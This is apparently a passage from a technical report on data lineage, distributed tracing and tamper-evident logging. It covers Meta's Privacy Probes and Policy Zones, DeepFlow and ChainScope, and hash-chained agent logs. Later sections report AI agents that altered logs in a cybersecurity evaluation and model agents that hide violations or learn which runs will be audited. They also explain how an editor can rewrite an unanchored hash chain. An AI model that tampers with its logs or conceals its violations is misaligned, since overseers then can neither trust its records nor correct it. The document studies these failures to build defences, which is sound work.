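| A list with "Catholic" and "Christian" | A count of 2 | No match | Low |

The count depends on the religion data just as the other two logged values do, but it shares no text with its source, so the match-set misses it. The match-set is therefore close to where-provenance, which follows only copied values. The full-set keeps the pair linking the count to its source, along with many pairs that had no data flow between them, and Meta sends the full-set to human reviewers. PASS, the Harvard storage system, also accepted false connections to avoid missing real ones.

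Matching can also find flows that don't exist. If a request carries the number 2 in one field and an unrelated 2 ends up in a log, the two values match. Meta's description of the probes doesn't include a remedy for short or common values.

A separate Meta system for WhatsApp avoids most such coincidences by generating its own data. *Automated End-to-End Dynamic Taint Analysis for WhatsApp* (Cela, Ciancone and colleagues, 2024) describes software that operates test versions of the app as artificial users, enters made-up phone numbers and messages, and then searches the logs for them. The system does not follow the data through the app, so the data has to be unique enough to recognise at the sink, which real users' data may not be.

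The WhatsApp system reported 207 suspected leaks to developers, who fixed 89 of them and dismissed 111 as false alarms. In the same period, WhatsApp had 20 privacy-related flows serious enough for Meta's escalation process. The system detected only ten of them, even though it was mature and used carefully chosen data. Cela and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to the test versions, which log things that the released app does not. Privacy Probes run on real requests, so these figures are of little use for judging their accuracy.

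Sampling causes another kind of miss. If the probes examine a fraction *q* of requests at random, the chance that they miss a flow that occurs in *n* requests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Meta doesn't publish its sampling rate, but if it were one request in a thousand, the probes would almost certainly record a flow that occurs in 10,000 requests and would have a 99.9% chance of missing one that occurs only once. Sampling is therefore reasonable for web code that handles the same kind of request all day, but less suited to an agent, which may write a script, run it once and delete it.

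### Why a paraphrase escapes the match

A language model's output is more like the count than the copy. Suppose a shop's agent reads the complaint "My card was declined twice in Leeds on Friday" and writes "One customer in Yorkshire had trouble paying". The second sentence derives from the first, but neither contains the other. The pair would have low confidence and appear only in the full-set, so anyone who looked only at the match-set would conclude that the complaint hadn't flowed anywhere.

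Payload matching can miss even a direct quotation. Suppose the source payload is a whole prompt and the sink payload is a whole reply. If the reply quotes one sentence from the prompt among new sentences, neither text contains the other. Comparing the texts sentence by sentence would catch the quotation, but it would require many more comparisons and produce more coincidental matches.

Comparing meanings might catch the paraphrase about Yorkshire. It would not help if someone asked whether a customer was behind on payments and the model output "yes". That output reveals something from the customer's record, but the word "yes" is too common to be traced back to it.

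For model calls, that leaves the cautious assumption that the whole output derives from the whole input. Under this assumption, once a customer record enters an agent's input, almost everything the agent writes counts as customer data. CaMeL and FIDES address this problem.

### Why Meta moved to Policy Zones

A lineage record shows where data went but doesn't stop it from going there. Meta at first relied on what it calls point checks, which are conditions in the code that processes data or lists of who may open a dataset. An access list applies to a whole dataset, so data for different purposes has to be kept in separate datasets, even though the same code often processes both. Point checks also don't control what happens to data after access is granted, so permission to open customers.csv doesn't limit where a script may send the contents.

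Engineers could use lineage to find the copies and add checks to them as well. Meta found this workable on a small scale. On a larger scale, people had to keep auditing individual assets, and the lineage revealed a forbidden transfer only after it had happened. The approach stopped working when the company took on requirements that crossed dozens of systems.

Policy Zones, the replacement, use information flow control. Data has labels, and the system checks each movement of labelled data while the code runs. Meta explains this with an invented rule that banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not into banana bread:

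1. A web request reads from a database with the label `BANANA_DATA`. The system reports a violation, because it has no information about the purpose of the request.
2. An engineer gives the request the same label, which creates a zone around it. The system now reports that data leaves the zone for two logs, B and C.
3. The engineer labels log B, where banana data is allowed, and removes the code that writes banana data to log C.
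4. No violations remain, so the engineer switches the zone from logging to enforcement. If a developer later adds a write to a destination outside the zone, the system blocks it.

In the warehouse, a job must pass two main tests. Every label on the tables it reads must permit the job's stated purpose, and the table it writes must have all of those labels. According to Meta, a parser extracts the inputs and outputs from each query, and a policy service applies the rules and issues a cryptographically signed token if the flow is allowed. The service that controls access to the tables checks the token to confirm that a read belongs to an approved flow. Previously, that service received only separate requests to read one table or write another and could not connect them.

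If every output inherits every label, the labels spread to data that no longer needs protection. Meta calls this label creep, and lets engineers stop it by reclassifying a flow. Each label has its own rules for when they may do so, and the grounds can include differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to hide individuals, or a review by human experts. For example, the count of religions is treated as religion data under the flow rules until someone reclassifies it, even though value matching finds no connection between the count and its source.

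Meta first tried to write such exceptions into the policies, but the policies became so intricate that engineers couldn't work out why the system had blocked a flow. Meta replaced them with flat, readable labels and handled the subtleties through reclassification, which returned more of the difficult judgements to people.

### What people still had to label

For each new requirement, someone has to decide which source assets it covers and label them, with help from classifiers. Someone also has to deal with each resulting violation by labelling the destination, blocking the flow, or declaring that the restricted data doesn't reach the destination. Meta estimates that a complex requirement involves hundreds or even thousands of engineers.

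Lineage makes this work manageable. A tool starts from the labelled sources, follows the high-confidence flows, and stops at assets connected only by a low-confidence flow. A developer, or in simple cases an automated rule, then includes or excludes each of these assets. The tool repeats the process with the included assets as new sources. Excluding an asset also removes everything downstream of it, which saves a great deal of time, but one mistaken exclusion can hide a whole branch of the graph. Meta relies on Policy Zones as a second safeguard against this.

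Other tools reduce the labelling engineers have to do. In the warehouse, the system can copy a label to a new table if the developer's intention is clear from the context, and a training job can inherit labels from its data. Before engineers apply a new label to existing data, a simulation shows which jobs the label would break.

Meta's lineage tracking is still weakest for arbitrary code, such as a step in a warehouse job written in ordinary Hack, which the SQL parser can't analyse. Meta puts checks at the low-level calls where such code reads and writes data, then links the reads to later writes. But Meta acknowledges that this doesn't yet work for all processing, and for the rest it has gone back to storing data in separate silos.

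The script in the orders run is arbitrary code too. Suppose the shop had the same infrastructure and had labelled customers.csv. If the script read the file and contacted the outside server through the shop's own libraries, a zone could block the message before it left. The zone could also require a label on report.md, even if the script had used customers.csv only to leave out closed accounts. But if the script opened the file with Python's built-in function, and the shop had put no check beneath that function, the zone would neither record the read nor block the message. Meta's employees generally have no reason to avoid the company's libraries, so its system mostly has to catch mistakes, whereas someone writing a malicious script would look for a way around the checks.

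### Generative AI and a graph with billions of edges

In October 2025, Meta described how it had extended the system to generative AI, using its AI glasses as the example. A wearer can look at a building and ask what it is, and the question passes through several of Meta's systems on its way to an answer. Meta collects lineage at four stages:

- Privacy Probes follow the interaction data through the web servers.
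- Parsers extract its path through the logs and into the warehouse from logger configurations, SQL queries and processing logs.
- For each call to a language model, a recorder at the boundary between services notes which version of the model ran, its inputs and its response.
- Records of training jobs link warehouse tables to the models trained on them.

The third stage avoids the paraphrase problem by not comparing values. The input and the response belong to the same call, so the graph can connect them however different the words are. But the connection doesn't identify which part of the input mattered.

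PrivacyLib, a shared library, connects reads to writes across these systems. It logs a program's reads and the related writes under the same correlation key. If a job reads tables A and B and then writes C, the three log entries share a key, and the graph shows that C may depend on both. This works for code without any SQL, but it tracks lineage only for whole assets and leaves the same uncertainty about which inputs contributed. The library also applies privacy policies, so a product team gets recording and enforcement together.

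Meta uses the resulting graph to decide where to place Policy Zones. A training job that uses the glasses' data can start only if its purpose is permitted for all of its data assets. Meta separately checks for new or changed jobs.

*Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that the graph had billions of edges by June 2026. Jha and Aydin, both Meta engineers, described how the company compresses the graph and holds it in memory so that people can search it quickly. They also described using the graph to support "agentic analysis" that moves through it step by step, whereas provenance is usually a record of what agents did.

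### The figures Meta publishes

Meta publishes many figures for scale but far fewer for accuracy and cost. It reports that, in the warehouse alone, Policy Zones control access to millions of datasets and analyse tens of millions of data flows a day.

| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Over 100 million schemas in more than 100 data systems | The share of labels that are wrong or missing |
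| Lineage graph | Billions of edges | The share of real flows that the graph contains |
| Privacy Probes | The matching procedure | The sampling rate and the rates of false and missed matches |
| Policy Zones in the warehouse | Tens of millions of flows a day; trillions of consent checks an hour | The delay and computing power that the checks add |
| Labour | Thousands of engineers over about a decade, for the catalogue | Hours of work |

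The number of edges is a poor measure of coverage. A graph with billions of edges can still lack an important one, and a less careful method would produce even more edges, since the full-set adds one for every possible pair. Meta measures the coverage of its lineage and says the measurements have improved it, but gives no percentage. In October 2025 it described coverage of reads and writes as comprehensive, which is hard to reconcile with the warehouse processing that it still had to keep in silos.

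Meta says the first version of Policy Zones used too much computing power for its busiest systems. Simpler rules and changes to the programming languages later made the checks ten times as efficient. Meta doesn't give the original overhead, so an outsider can't tell whether the remaining overhead is 1% or 20%.

Meta likewise says its tools cut engineering effort "by orders of magnitude" without giving the hours before or after. It also doesn't break the work down into hours and lines of code per component, which the developers of the tracing system DeepFlow tried to do.

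## DeepFlow: what instrumentation costs and how tracing works without it

DeepFlow is a tracing system for microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Most tracing systems follow a user's request through these programs using code inside each one, called instrumentation. DeepFlow instead uses eBPF to record the programs' network messages from the kernel, then works out which messages belong to the same request. Shen, Zhang and colleagues described the system in *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow* (2023) and asked ten DeepFlow customers how much work instrumentation had taken without it.

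### What ten customers reported

All ten customers were Fortune Global 500 companies with tens of thousands of employees. Each answered for one project by choosing from ranges.

| Customer | Components in the project | Time to instrument one | Lines changed in one | Fault to fix, before DeepFlow | Fault to fix, with DeepFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–5 | Days | 21–100 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
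| 2 | Over 100 | Days | 1–20 | Hours | Hours |
| 3 | 5–10 | Hours | Over 100 | Hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | Over 100 | 1 hour | 1–20 | Hours | Minutes |
| 5 | 20–100 | Minutes | 0 | Hours | 1 hour |
| 6 | 10–20 | Hours | Over 100 | Minutes | Minutes |
| 7 | 5–10 | Hours | Over 100 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 10–20 | Minutes | 0 | Minutes | Minutes |
| 9 | 2–5 | Hours | 21–100 | Hours | 1 hour |
| 10 | Over 100 | 1 hour | 21–100 | 1 hour | 1 hour |

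Six of the ten customers spent hours or days instrumenting a single component. Three changed more than 100 lines per component, which Shen and colleagues round up to "hundreds". The number of lines is a poor guide to the time needed. Customer 2 spent days changing at most 20 lines, perhaps because finding the right places in the code took longer than editing them.

With ten answers, each company accounts for ten percentage points. The sample probably leans towards companies that found instrumentation hard, since all ten were customers of a product that avoids it. Seven of the paper's 16 authors worked at Yunshan Networks, the company behind DeepFlow. The answers date from 2023 or earlier, before coding agents could do much of the instrumentation work.

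Shen and colleagues report in their abstract that DeepFlow cut troubleshooting time from several hours to a few minutes. They also published the raw customer answers, in which only customer 4 reported a change that large. For three others, troubleshooting time fell from hours to about one hour, and for six it stayed in the same range. Customer 10 reported no reduction in workload. Customer 2 valued DeepFlow for components written in Go and Rust but found it not very useful for Java, where an existing tracer was already sufficient.

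Some microservice systems have as many as 1,500 components. Instrumenting one that size might take one person a little over four years. This rough estimate counts "minutes" as half an hour, "hours" as four hours and "days" as 16 working hours, so the ten answers average 5.1 hours per component, or 7,650 hours in total. The two "days" answers account for most of the total, and counting each as a 40-hour week would nearly double it. The work could also take less time than estimated, because the second component in a given language is usually faster to instrument than the first, and shared libraries like Meta's can cover many components at once.

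### Where the work goes

The survey measured only the first insertion of the code. A developer has to read a component, choose where its spans begin and end, and add code to pass on the trace identifier. Automatic instrumentation, which adds recording code to a program without editing its source, removes much of this work for the libraries it supports, but coverage is rarely complete. *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026) describes an earlier study of ten companies, eight of which used distributed tracing in the systems studied. The three largest systems still needed handwritten code, partly because the automatic tools did not cover older services.

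Instrumentation also makes work for the tracing system's own developers, who have to write and maintain a library for every programming language. If a language has no library, services written in it are missing from the trace. Hong, Castellano and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ChainScope* by deliberately slowing two services in a hotel-booking system. One was memcached, a cache written in C. The tracer Jaeger has no library for plain C, so its traces attributed memcached's delay to the service that had called it.

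Updating the instrumentation also takes time. Users of a tracer that modifies source code have to recompile and redeploy every component it instruments, even when nothing else in the component has changed.

Operators can't add tracing code to closed-source components, however much work they do. Shen and colleagues describe companies that host online games for outside studios. The studios deliver the game servers without source code, so the hosting company can't instrument them, even though it is responsible for keeping them running.

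The remaining problem is that people skip some of the instrumentation work. One DeepFlow customer had a web address that kept timing out. Its developers had been in a hurry and left some components uninstrumented, and they spent a day looking for the fault. The operators then installed DeepFlow while the service was running and within 15 minutes traced the fault to one copy of Nginx, a program that forwards web requests.

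Coding agents may reduce the work of adding instrumentation. Quesma's *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry* (January 2026) tested 14 models on adding tracing to small services, typically of about 300 lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 29% of its attempts. A typical failure was code that compiled and ran but merged two separate user actions into one trace.

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, tested newer models in July. They removed the logging and tracing code from 1,223 pieces of existing software and asked the models to restore it. Even with examples from the same file, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.63 out of 1 for placing the code correctly and 0.40 for recording the right things. The second score measures how closely the wording matches the original code, so a model loses points for recording something different but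 equally useful.

Tao and colleagues also had the models build 200 whole systems, then caused faults in those systems, such as a database outage. The logs showed explicit signs of at most 14% of the faults, or 21% excluding services that never ran. Models have improved quickly since both tests, so the scores probably understate what the newest ones can do. But even a perfect coding agent could not instrument a game server if the operator doesn't have its source code.

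### Hooks on ten system calls

DeepFlow runs a collector on every machine. The collector's eBPF programs run at the start and end of ten system calls, five that receive data (`read`, `readv`, `recvfrom`, `recvmsg` and `recvmmsg`) and five that send it (`write`, `writev`, `sendto`, `sendmsg` and `sendmmsg`). Shen and colleagues chose these calls because microservices use them to exchange messages, whatever language they are written in. The collector therefore replaces a separate library for each language, and operators can install it without restarting anything.

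For each call, DeepFlow records the process, thread, connection, time, size, some of the data, and the TCP sequence number. TCP, the protocol that carries most traffic between microservices, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can put them back in order.

The collector then turns these records into spans:

1. It inspects the data on each new connection to recognise the protocol, such as HTTP or the one MySQL databases use.
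2. It uses the protocol's rules to classify each message as a request or a response.
3. It pairs each response with its request. If the protocol always answers in order, the first response belongs to the first request. If responses can overtake one another, the collector uses the number that the protocol itself gives each exchange.

Each pair becomes a span that starts with the request and ends with the response.

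Encrypted data is unreadable by the time it reaches a system call. DeepFlow can instead hook functions inside the program, such as those of its encryption library, where the data is still readable. Each of these hooks takes about 6,150 nanoseconds, whereas DeepFlow adds between 277 and 889 nanoseconds to an ordinary system call.

### Joining the spans of one request

Application-level tracers join spans through context propagation, but DeepFlow adds no identifier to the messages. It relies mainly on three clues that are already there:

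- **Thread.** A thread is one sequence of steps within a process. If a thread receives a request on one connection and then sends a request on another, DeepFlow treats the first as the cause of the second and gives both spans the same label.
- **Request identifier.** Proxies, which forward requests between programs, may move a request from one thread to another. Nginx and similar proxies can add a header called X-Request-ID to each request, and DeepFlow matches on that.
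- **TCP sequence number.** Forwarding a message across a network normally leaves this number unchanged, so the sender's record and the receiver's record of the message have the same one.

The second and third clues are identifiers that other software passes along for other purposes. If a program uses OpenTelemetry, DeepFlow can also read its trace identifiers.

Suppose a shop's website calls an order service, which calls a database. DeepFlow records each internal call at both ends, which gives five spans. The labels and numbers below are invented.

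| Span | Where DeepFlow recorded it | Thread label | TCP sequence number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website, receiving the user's request | W | 1000 |
| 2 | Website, calling the order service | W | 5000 |
| 3 | Order service, receiving that call | O | 5000 |
| 4 | Order service, calling the database | O | 8200 |
| 5 | Database, receiving that call | D | 8200 |

DeepFlow assembles a trace only when someone asks for it. If an operator notices that span 4 is slow and selects it, the search runs as follows:

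1. DeepFlow looks for spans with label O or number 8200, and finds spans 3 and 5.
2. Span 3 adds the number 5000 to the search and span 5 adds the label D. DeepFlow finds span 2.
3. Span 2 adds the label W, which leads to span 1.
4. Span 1 adds the number 1000, but no other span has it. The set has stopped growing, so the search ends.

By default, the search stops after 30 rounds even if the set is still growing. DeepFlow then applies 16 rules to choose a parent for each span, based on where it recorded the span, the start and end times, and the span and message types. In the example, the result should be a chain from the user's request to the database query.

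The thread clue relies on the order of events. It is evidence that the website called the order service while handling the user's request, but it does not show that any of the user's data went into the call, so it does not establish derivation in PROV's sense.

### Why message queues break the chain

A message queue is a program that stores jobs until another program is ready for them. Suppose the order service now puts each order in a queue instead of calling the database directly, and a warehouse program collects the orders later. Ana's order arrives, then Ben's. The queue confirms that it has stored each one, which completes the spans for the order service's calls.

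When the warehouse program collects Ana's order, the data travels over a different connection with unrelated sequence numbers. The queue's thread has handled other messages in the meantime, so the thread label doesn't lead back to Ana's request either. The only link between the two events is in the queue's memory, and no system call exposes it.

DeepFlow may also merge the two orders. It assumes that a thread handles one message at a time, so it treats two receiving calls in a row as parts of the same message. If the queue's thread reads Ana's order and Ben's before it sends anything, that assumption is false. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFlow can't handle message queues and leave the problem to future work. With application-level instrumentation, a developer can solve this problem by storing the trace identifier in the job.

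DeepFlow can still help diagnose problems in a queue. One customer's operators had spent six hours investigating dropped connections before DeepFlow's network measurements led them, within a minute, to a backlog in RabbitMQ, a widely used queue program. Identifying the overloaded program is much easier than following one job through it.

### Overhead

Shen and colleagues measured how many requests per second two demonstration applications could handle with and without tracing. They also ran a stress test on an Nginx server.

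| Test | No tracing | Application-level tracer | DeepFlow | Spans per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Boot demo | 1,420 | 1,360 (Jaeger) | 1,320 | Jaeger 4, DeepFlow 18 |
| Istio Bookinfo | 670 | 650 (Zipkin) | 640 | Zipkin 6, DeepFlow 38 |
| Nginx stress test | 44,000 | Not tested | 27,000 | Not reported |

In the first test, Jaeger reduced throughput by 4% and DeepFlow by 7%. In the second, Zipkin reduced it by 3% and DeepFlow by 4.5%. DeepFlow produced several times as many spans for this modest extra overhead, but the span counts overstate the difference in coverage because some of DeepFlow's spans describe the same call from different points, as spans 2 and 3 do in the example.

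The paper's overall figure of at most 7% excludes the stress test, in which throughput fell by 39%. Shen and colleagues argue that this test overstates the slowdown because the server did only about a millisecond of work per request, much less than a real service does. An AI agent may wait seconds for each reply from the model, so an extra microsecond per system call would hardly matter unless one of its tools made an enormous number of calls.

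### ChainScope and identifiers in the kernel

DeepFlow's clues are less reliable when a server is busy. When Hong and colleagues sent 100,000 requests through an Nginx proxy to an Nginx web server, DeepFlow completely reconstructed 21% of the traces. Beyla, an eBPF tracer from Grafana Labs, reconstructed 90%, and the researchers' own system, ChainScope, reconstructed 100%.

DeepFlow and Beyla did much better with 1,000 to 10,000 requests than at the higher load. Hong and colleagues suggest that at the higher load both systems either missed events because they couldn't keep up, or incorrectly tracked how a proxy switches between requests. A proxy's thread may receive part of request A, then all of request B, and forward B first. Matching messages by thread and order can then connect the wrong ones.

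DeepFlow could not produce an end-to-end trace in the hotel-booking system. The system's services communicate through gRPC, which lets many requests share one connection, and they hand requests from one thread to another. Matching messages by sequence number also failed, because Linux sometimes merges neighbouring pieces of TCP data as they arrive. The sender's machine may then record two messages where the receiver's records only one, which leaves at least one of the sender's sequence numbers without a match.

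ChainScope goes back to passing an identifier, but does so in the kernel. One eBPF program writes the trace identifier into the header of outgoing network packets, and another reads it on the receiving machine. The applications don't need to change, and encryption doesn't interfere because the packet header is outside the encrypted data. *CrossTrace* (Phan, 2025) had described a similar method that uses the TCP header and matches spans with over 90% accuracy.

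Inside each program, ChainScope still has to infer which incoming request caused which outgoing one. For gRPC and for languages that run many small tasks on one thread, it needs plug-ins that hook into the program, some of them language-specific. These plug-ins require some of the work that kernel recording was meant to avoid.

Passing an identifier between machines makes sampling possible, because the first machine can decide whether to record a request and the others can follow its decision. DeepFlow has to collect everything before it can determine which spans belong together. When ChainScope recorded 1% of requests, the Nginx servers lost less than 4% of their throughput.

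For provenance, though, the results at full recording matter more than those from sampling. With 5,000 simultaneous requests to the hotel system, ChainScope failed to reconstruct about 19% of traces between machines at full recording, compared with 0.3% at a 1% sample. These failures occur because the packet header has too little room when many requests share a connection.

Hong and colleagues chose the tests and configured the rival systems, and the heavy loads suit ChainScope's design. When the hotel system handled one request at a time, none of the three tracers lost anything, and a machine running a single agent is closer to that case than to the heavy loads. ChainScope works best inside a data centre whose network the operator controls, because firewalls elsewhere may remove the identifier from the packets.

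Developers of AI compilers face the same choice between passing identifiers and inferring connections. These compilers turn a model's description into a program for particular hardware. They merge, split and delete operations as they do so, so an original operation may have no single counterpart in the result. Developers can tag each operation and modify every compiler stage to carry the tags forward. Tian and Liu (2026), in *Provenance Tracking in AI Compilers through the Lens of Coalgebra*, instead observe each rewrite and infer provenance from the actions that make up the rewrite. If the compiler merges a convolution and the function applied after it into one operation, the record relates both originals to the merged one. This increased compile time by 5% and 12% on two small models. Their prototype still attaches metadata to operations and adds a decorator to each stage that rewrites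 them, so it differs less from tagging in practice than in theory. They did not test how often the recorded connections were correct.

### The orders run with DeepFlow

If the shop had installed DeepFlow on the agent's machine, DeepFlow would have recorded the script's connection to the outside server without help from the script's author. Flowcept, in the setup described earlier, would have missed that connection. DeepFlow would also have recorded the agent's calls to the model provider.

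DeepFlow would probably have put the model call and the script's message in separate traces, however. The model's reply arrived in the control loop's process, while the script sent its message from a separate process with its own thread. The two processes exchanged no network message, so there was no sequence number or request identifier to match. The operator would see that the machine contacted an unfamiliar server shortly after a model call, but would have to guess whether the two events were related. AgentSight, which applies eBPF to agents, is meant to link them.

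The design that Shen and colleagues describe would also produce no span when customers.csv is read. Programs use `read` for both files and network connections, but DeepFlow builds its spans from requests and responses, and reading a file from disk involves neither. DeepFlow now has an option to trace file access, which Hong and colleagues switched off for their comparison.

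## Agent logs that the agent can alter, and hash-chained records

Flowcept, OpenTelemetry and Meta's libraries record from inside the monitored software, which works as long as that software doesn't interfere with the recorder. An agent that can run commands may interfere with it. The agent's commands normally run under the same user account as its control loop, and the operating system grants permissions by account, so if the loop can write to a log file, a script that the agent starts usually can too. The script may also be able to edit the recording library or change the settings that enable it.

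METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026). Rein argues that developers should treat recorders as security-critical infrastructure, because recording an adversarial agent helps only if the agent can't subvert the recording. Rein adds that current models are still bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation altered some logs they could reach, though investigators at Redwood Research saw no successful edit to the original record behind the transcripts.

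### Five ways a log can be wrong

An agent's log can fail in five ways, which call for different defences.

| Failure | Example from the orders run |
|---|---|
| An action takes place outside the instrumented path | The script reads customers.csv with ordinary Python code that the agent's recorder does not cover |
| The instrumentation is gone | A new version of the command tool lacks the decorator |
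| An entry is false | The log names regions.csv, but the script read customers.csv |
| Someone edits or deletes an entry later | The log named customers.csv until the next day |
| The recorder never writes the entry | The recorder detects the read, but the disk is full |

Any of these can happen by accident. Developers forget to add decorators, recorders drop events when a machine is overloaded, and an agent short of disk space may delete a folder of logs along with other old files. An outside attacker may do the same things on purpose, by breaking into the machine or by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An agent may also interfere with its log because doing so helps it score well on its task.

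The operator, the company that runs the agent, has the most access to the logs and sometimes the strongest motive to alter them. If the shop in the orders run bought its agent as a service, the seller would hold the log that shows whether customer data leaked. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent matches purchase orders with invoices and delivery receipts. The company's internal audit team uses a second agent to repeat the matching from the provider's logs. If an operator with access to the machine has rewritten those logs, the second agent repeats the matching on false data and finds nothing wrong.

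A missing line looks much the same whoever removed it, so investigators can seldom tell from the log alone who did. But which defence would have worked depends on who removed the line. File permissions can stop an agent from altering a log, but they can't stop an operator with administrator rights.

### When audits deter an agent that can conceal

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), the economists Gans and Holden study an agent that expects someone to check its records. They adapt the economics of law enforcement, where a standard result is that large penalties can make up for rare inspections. Their model makes these assumptions:

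- The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal.
- Concealment costs the agent something and makes an audit less likely to find the violation.
- The provider commits to a probability of auditing, and the agent knows what it is.
- The provider writes the agent's training objective, so it can make the sanction as large as it likes. With people, wealth limits the size of a fine.

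A simplified version fits in one line. Let *g* be the agent's gain from the violation compared with the authorised action, *c* the cost of concealment, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit finds the violation, and *S* the sanction. Violating is then worth

*g* − *c* − *p* · *d* · *S*

and the agent behaves if this is negative for every form of concealment open to it.

In this invented example, an agent loses 20 points as a sanction if an audit finds its violation. The audit finds it 90% of the time if the agent hides nothing. An agent that hides its tracks loses 2 points for doing so, but lowers that chance to 30%. Agent A would gain 3 points from the violation and agent B would gain 10.

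| Audit probability | Agent | Value of violating openly | Value of violating and concealing | What the agent does | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 1.2 | 0.4 | Violates openly | 9% |
| 10% | B | 8.2 | 7.4 | Violates openly | 9% |
| 25% | A | −1.5 | −0.5 | Behaves | – |
| 25% | B | 5.5 | 6.5 | Violates and conceals | 7.5% |

More auditing deters A, but it also makes concealment worthwhile for B. The provider now audits two and a half times as often but is less likely to catch B. Gans and Holden prove that more auditing never makes an agent that keeps violating conceal less, and they give the condition under which the agent becomes less likely to be caught. They also show that the harm such an agent does to third parties can rise.

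A provider that counted only the violations it caught would overestimate how much violations fell. Over 100 runs of each agent, it would expect to catch 18 violations at the lower audit rate and 7.5 at the higher one, a fall of 58%, while actual violations would fall by 50%.

The provider can deter B only if the audit probability is at least (*g* − *c*) / (*d* · *S*) for both of B's options. For concealment that is 8 / (0.3 × 20), or 133%, so even auditing every run would not be enough. If the provider raises the sanction to 1,000 points, the requirement drops to 2.7%. Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent if the provider can raise sanctions enough, some evidence survives concealment, and the agent can't find out in advance which runs the provider will audit.

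If B can erase all the evidence at a loss of 6 points, audits never detect the violation, so *d* is zero and the violation is worth 4 points whatever the audit probability or the sanction. The provider has to change something else. It could give the agent 5 points for stopping when it can't finish the task properly, which reduces the gain from violating to 5, less than the 6 points needed to erase the evidence. It could also move the log somewhere that erasing it takes more than 10 points or is impossible.

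A separate problem arises if the agent can find out which runs will be audited. If B can learn this for 1 point, it will commit violations only in the unaudited runs, for an average gain of (1 − *p*) × 10 − 1. The provider would have to audit 90% of runs to make that unprofitable, and a larger sanction wouldn't help because B never gets caught.

Secretly repeating a random check also makes cheating harder to deter. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a check of one in ten items from a submitted batch. If a cheat gets only one draw, a penalty nine times the gain is enough to deter them. If they can secretly make five draws and use any that misses the bad item, the penalty must be 99,999 times the gain.

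Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the July incident. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, so they attribute the failure to the agents' incentives. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by an OpenAI model, stopping earned nothing, and the worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification from the task. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse than giving up. The provider had also fixed its scoring method in advance, which made the method worth investigating.

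Gans and Holden's model assumes that agents weigh sanctions correctly, and they acknowledge that a sanction on paper need not change how an agent ranks its actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor was only one agent, and it had unusual instructions to create conflict. In its reasoning, it treated each report against it as more conflict. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on 20 small coding tasks. A threat of review deterred one model, while one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model. A third of the cheating agents had considered whether they would be caught.

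### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, the function most of these systems use, produces 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to everything before it. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, its hash is

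*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the log of the orders run has three entries, and someone later changes "customers.csv" to "regions.csv" in the second. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

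| Entry | Text after the edit | Hash stored in the log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent ran the script | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | Script read regions.csv | b07c | 51e8 |
| 3 | Script sent 48 kB to an outside server | 9d24 | c6f3 |

A verifier recomputes each hash in order. The hash of entry 1 matches the recorded hash. The hash of entry 2 does not, because its text has changed. The hash of entry 3 also fails to match, even though its text is unchanged, because it depends on the hash of entry 2.

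This catches only a careless editor, because someone who can write to the file can also replace b07c with 51e8 and 9d24 with c6f3, and the altered log then passes every check. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, since the first two entries form a valid chain without it.

The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the writer can't reach. Anyone who holds "three entries, 9d24" can tell that the log ending in c6f3 is not the original, and that a log with two entries is too short. The copy protects only the entries made before it. If the system sends out the latest hash once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries without causing a mismatch.

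Chains can also break by accident. The verifier must hash exactly the same bytes as the writer, so verification fails if the two programs store a record's fields in a different order. A change of format can do more damage. The documentation of *waxseal*, another hash-chain library for agents, describes a production system that began to include more fields in its hashes without marking which entries followed the old rule. Every older entry then failed verification, as if it had been tampered with. Waxseal therefore checks each entry under the rule in force when it was written. Format changes are a practical concern for agent logs because the agent conventions described earlier change often.

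### Signatures, and keys that change over time

A digital signature makes it harder to alter a hash chain undetected. The recorder signs each entry, or the latest hash, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder who edits an entry can recompute the hashes but can't produce a valid signature for them without the private key.

How well a signature protects a log depends on who can use the signing key. If the key is in a file that the agent's account can read, the agent can sign a false history. A separate key service can keep the key itself out of the agent's reach, but an agent with permission to use the service can still get false records signed. The operator usually controls the key, so a signature does little to reassure a customer who suspects the operator.

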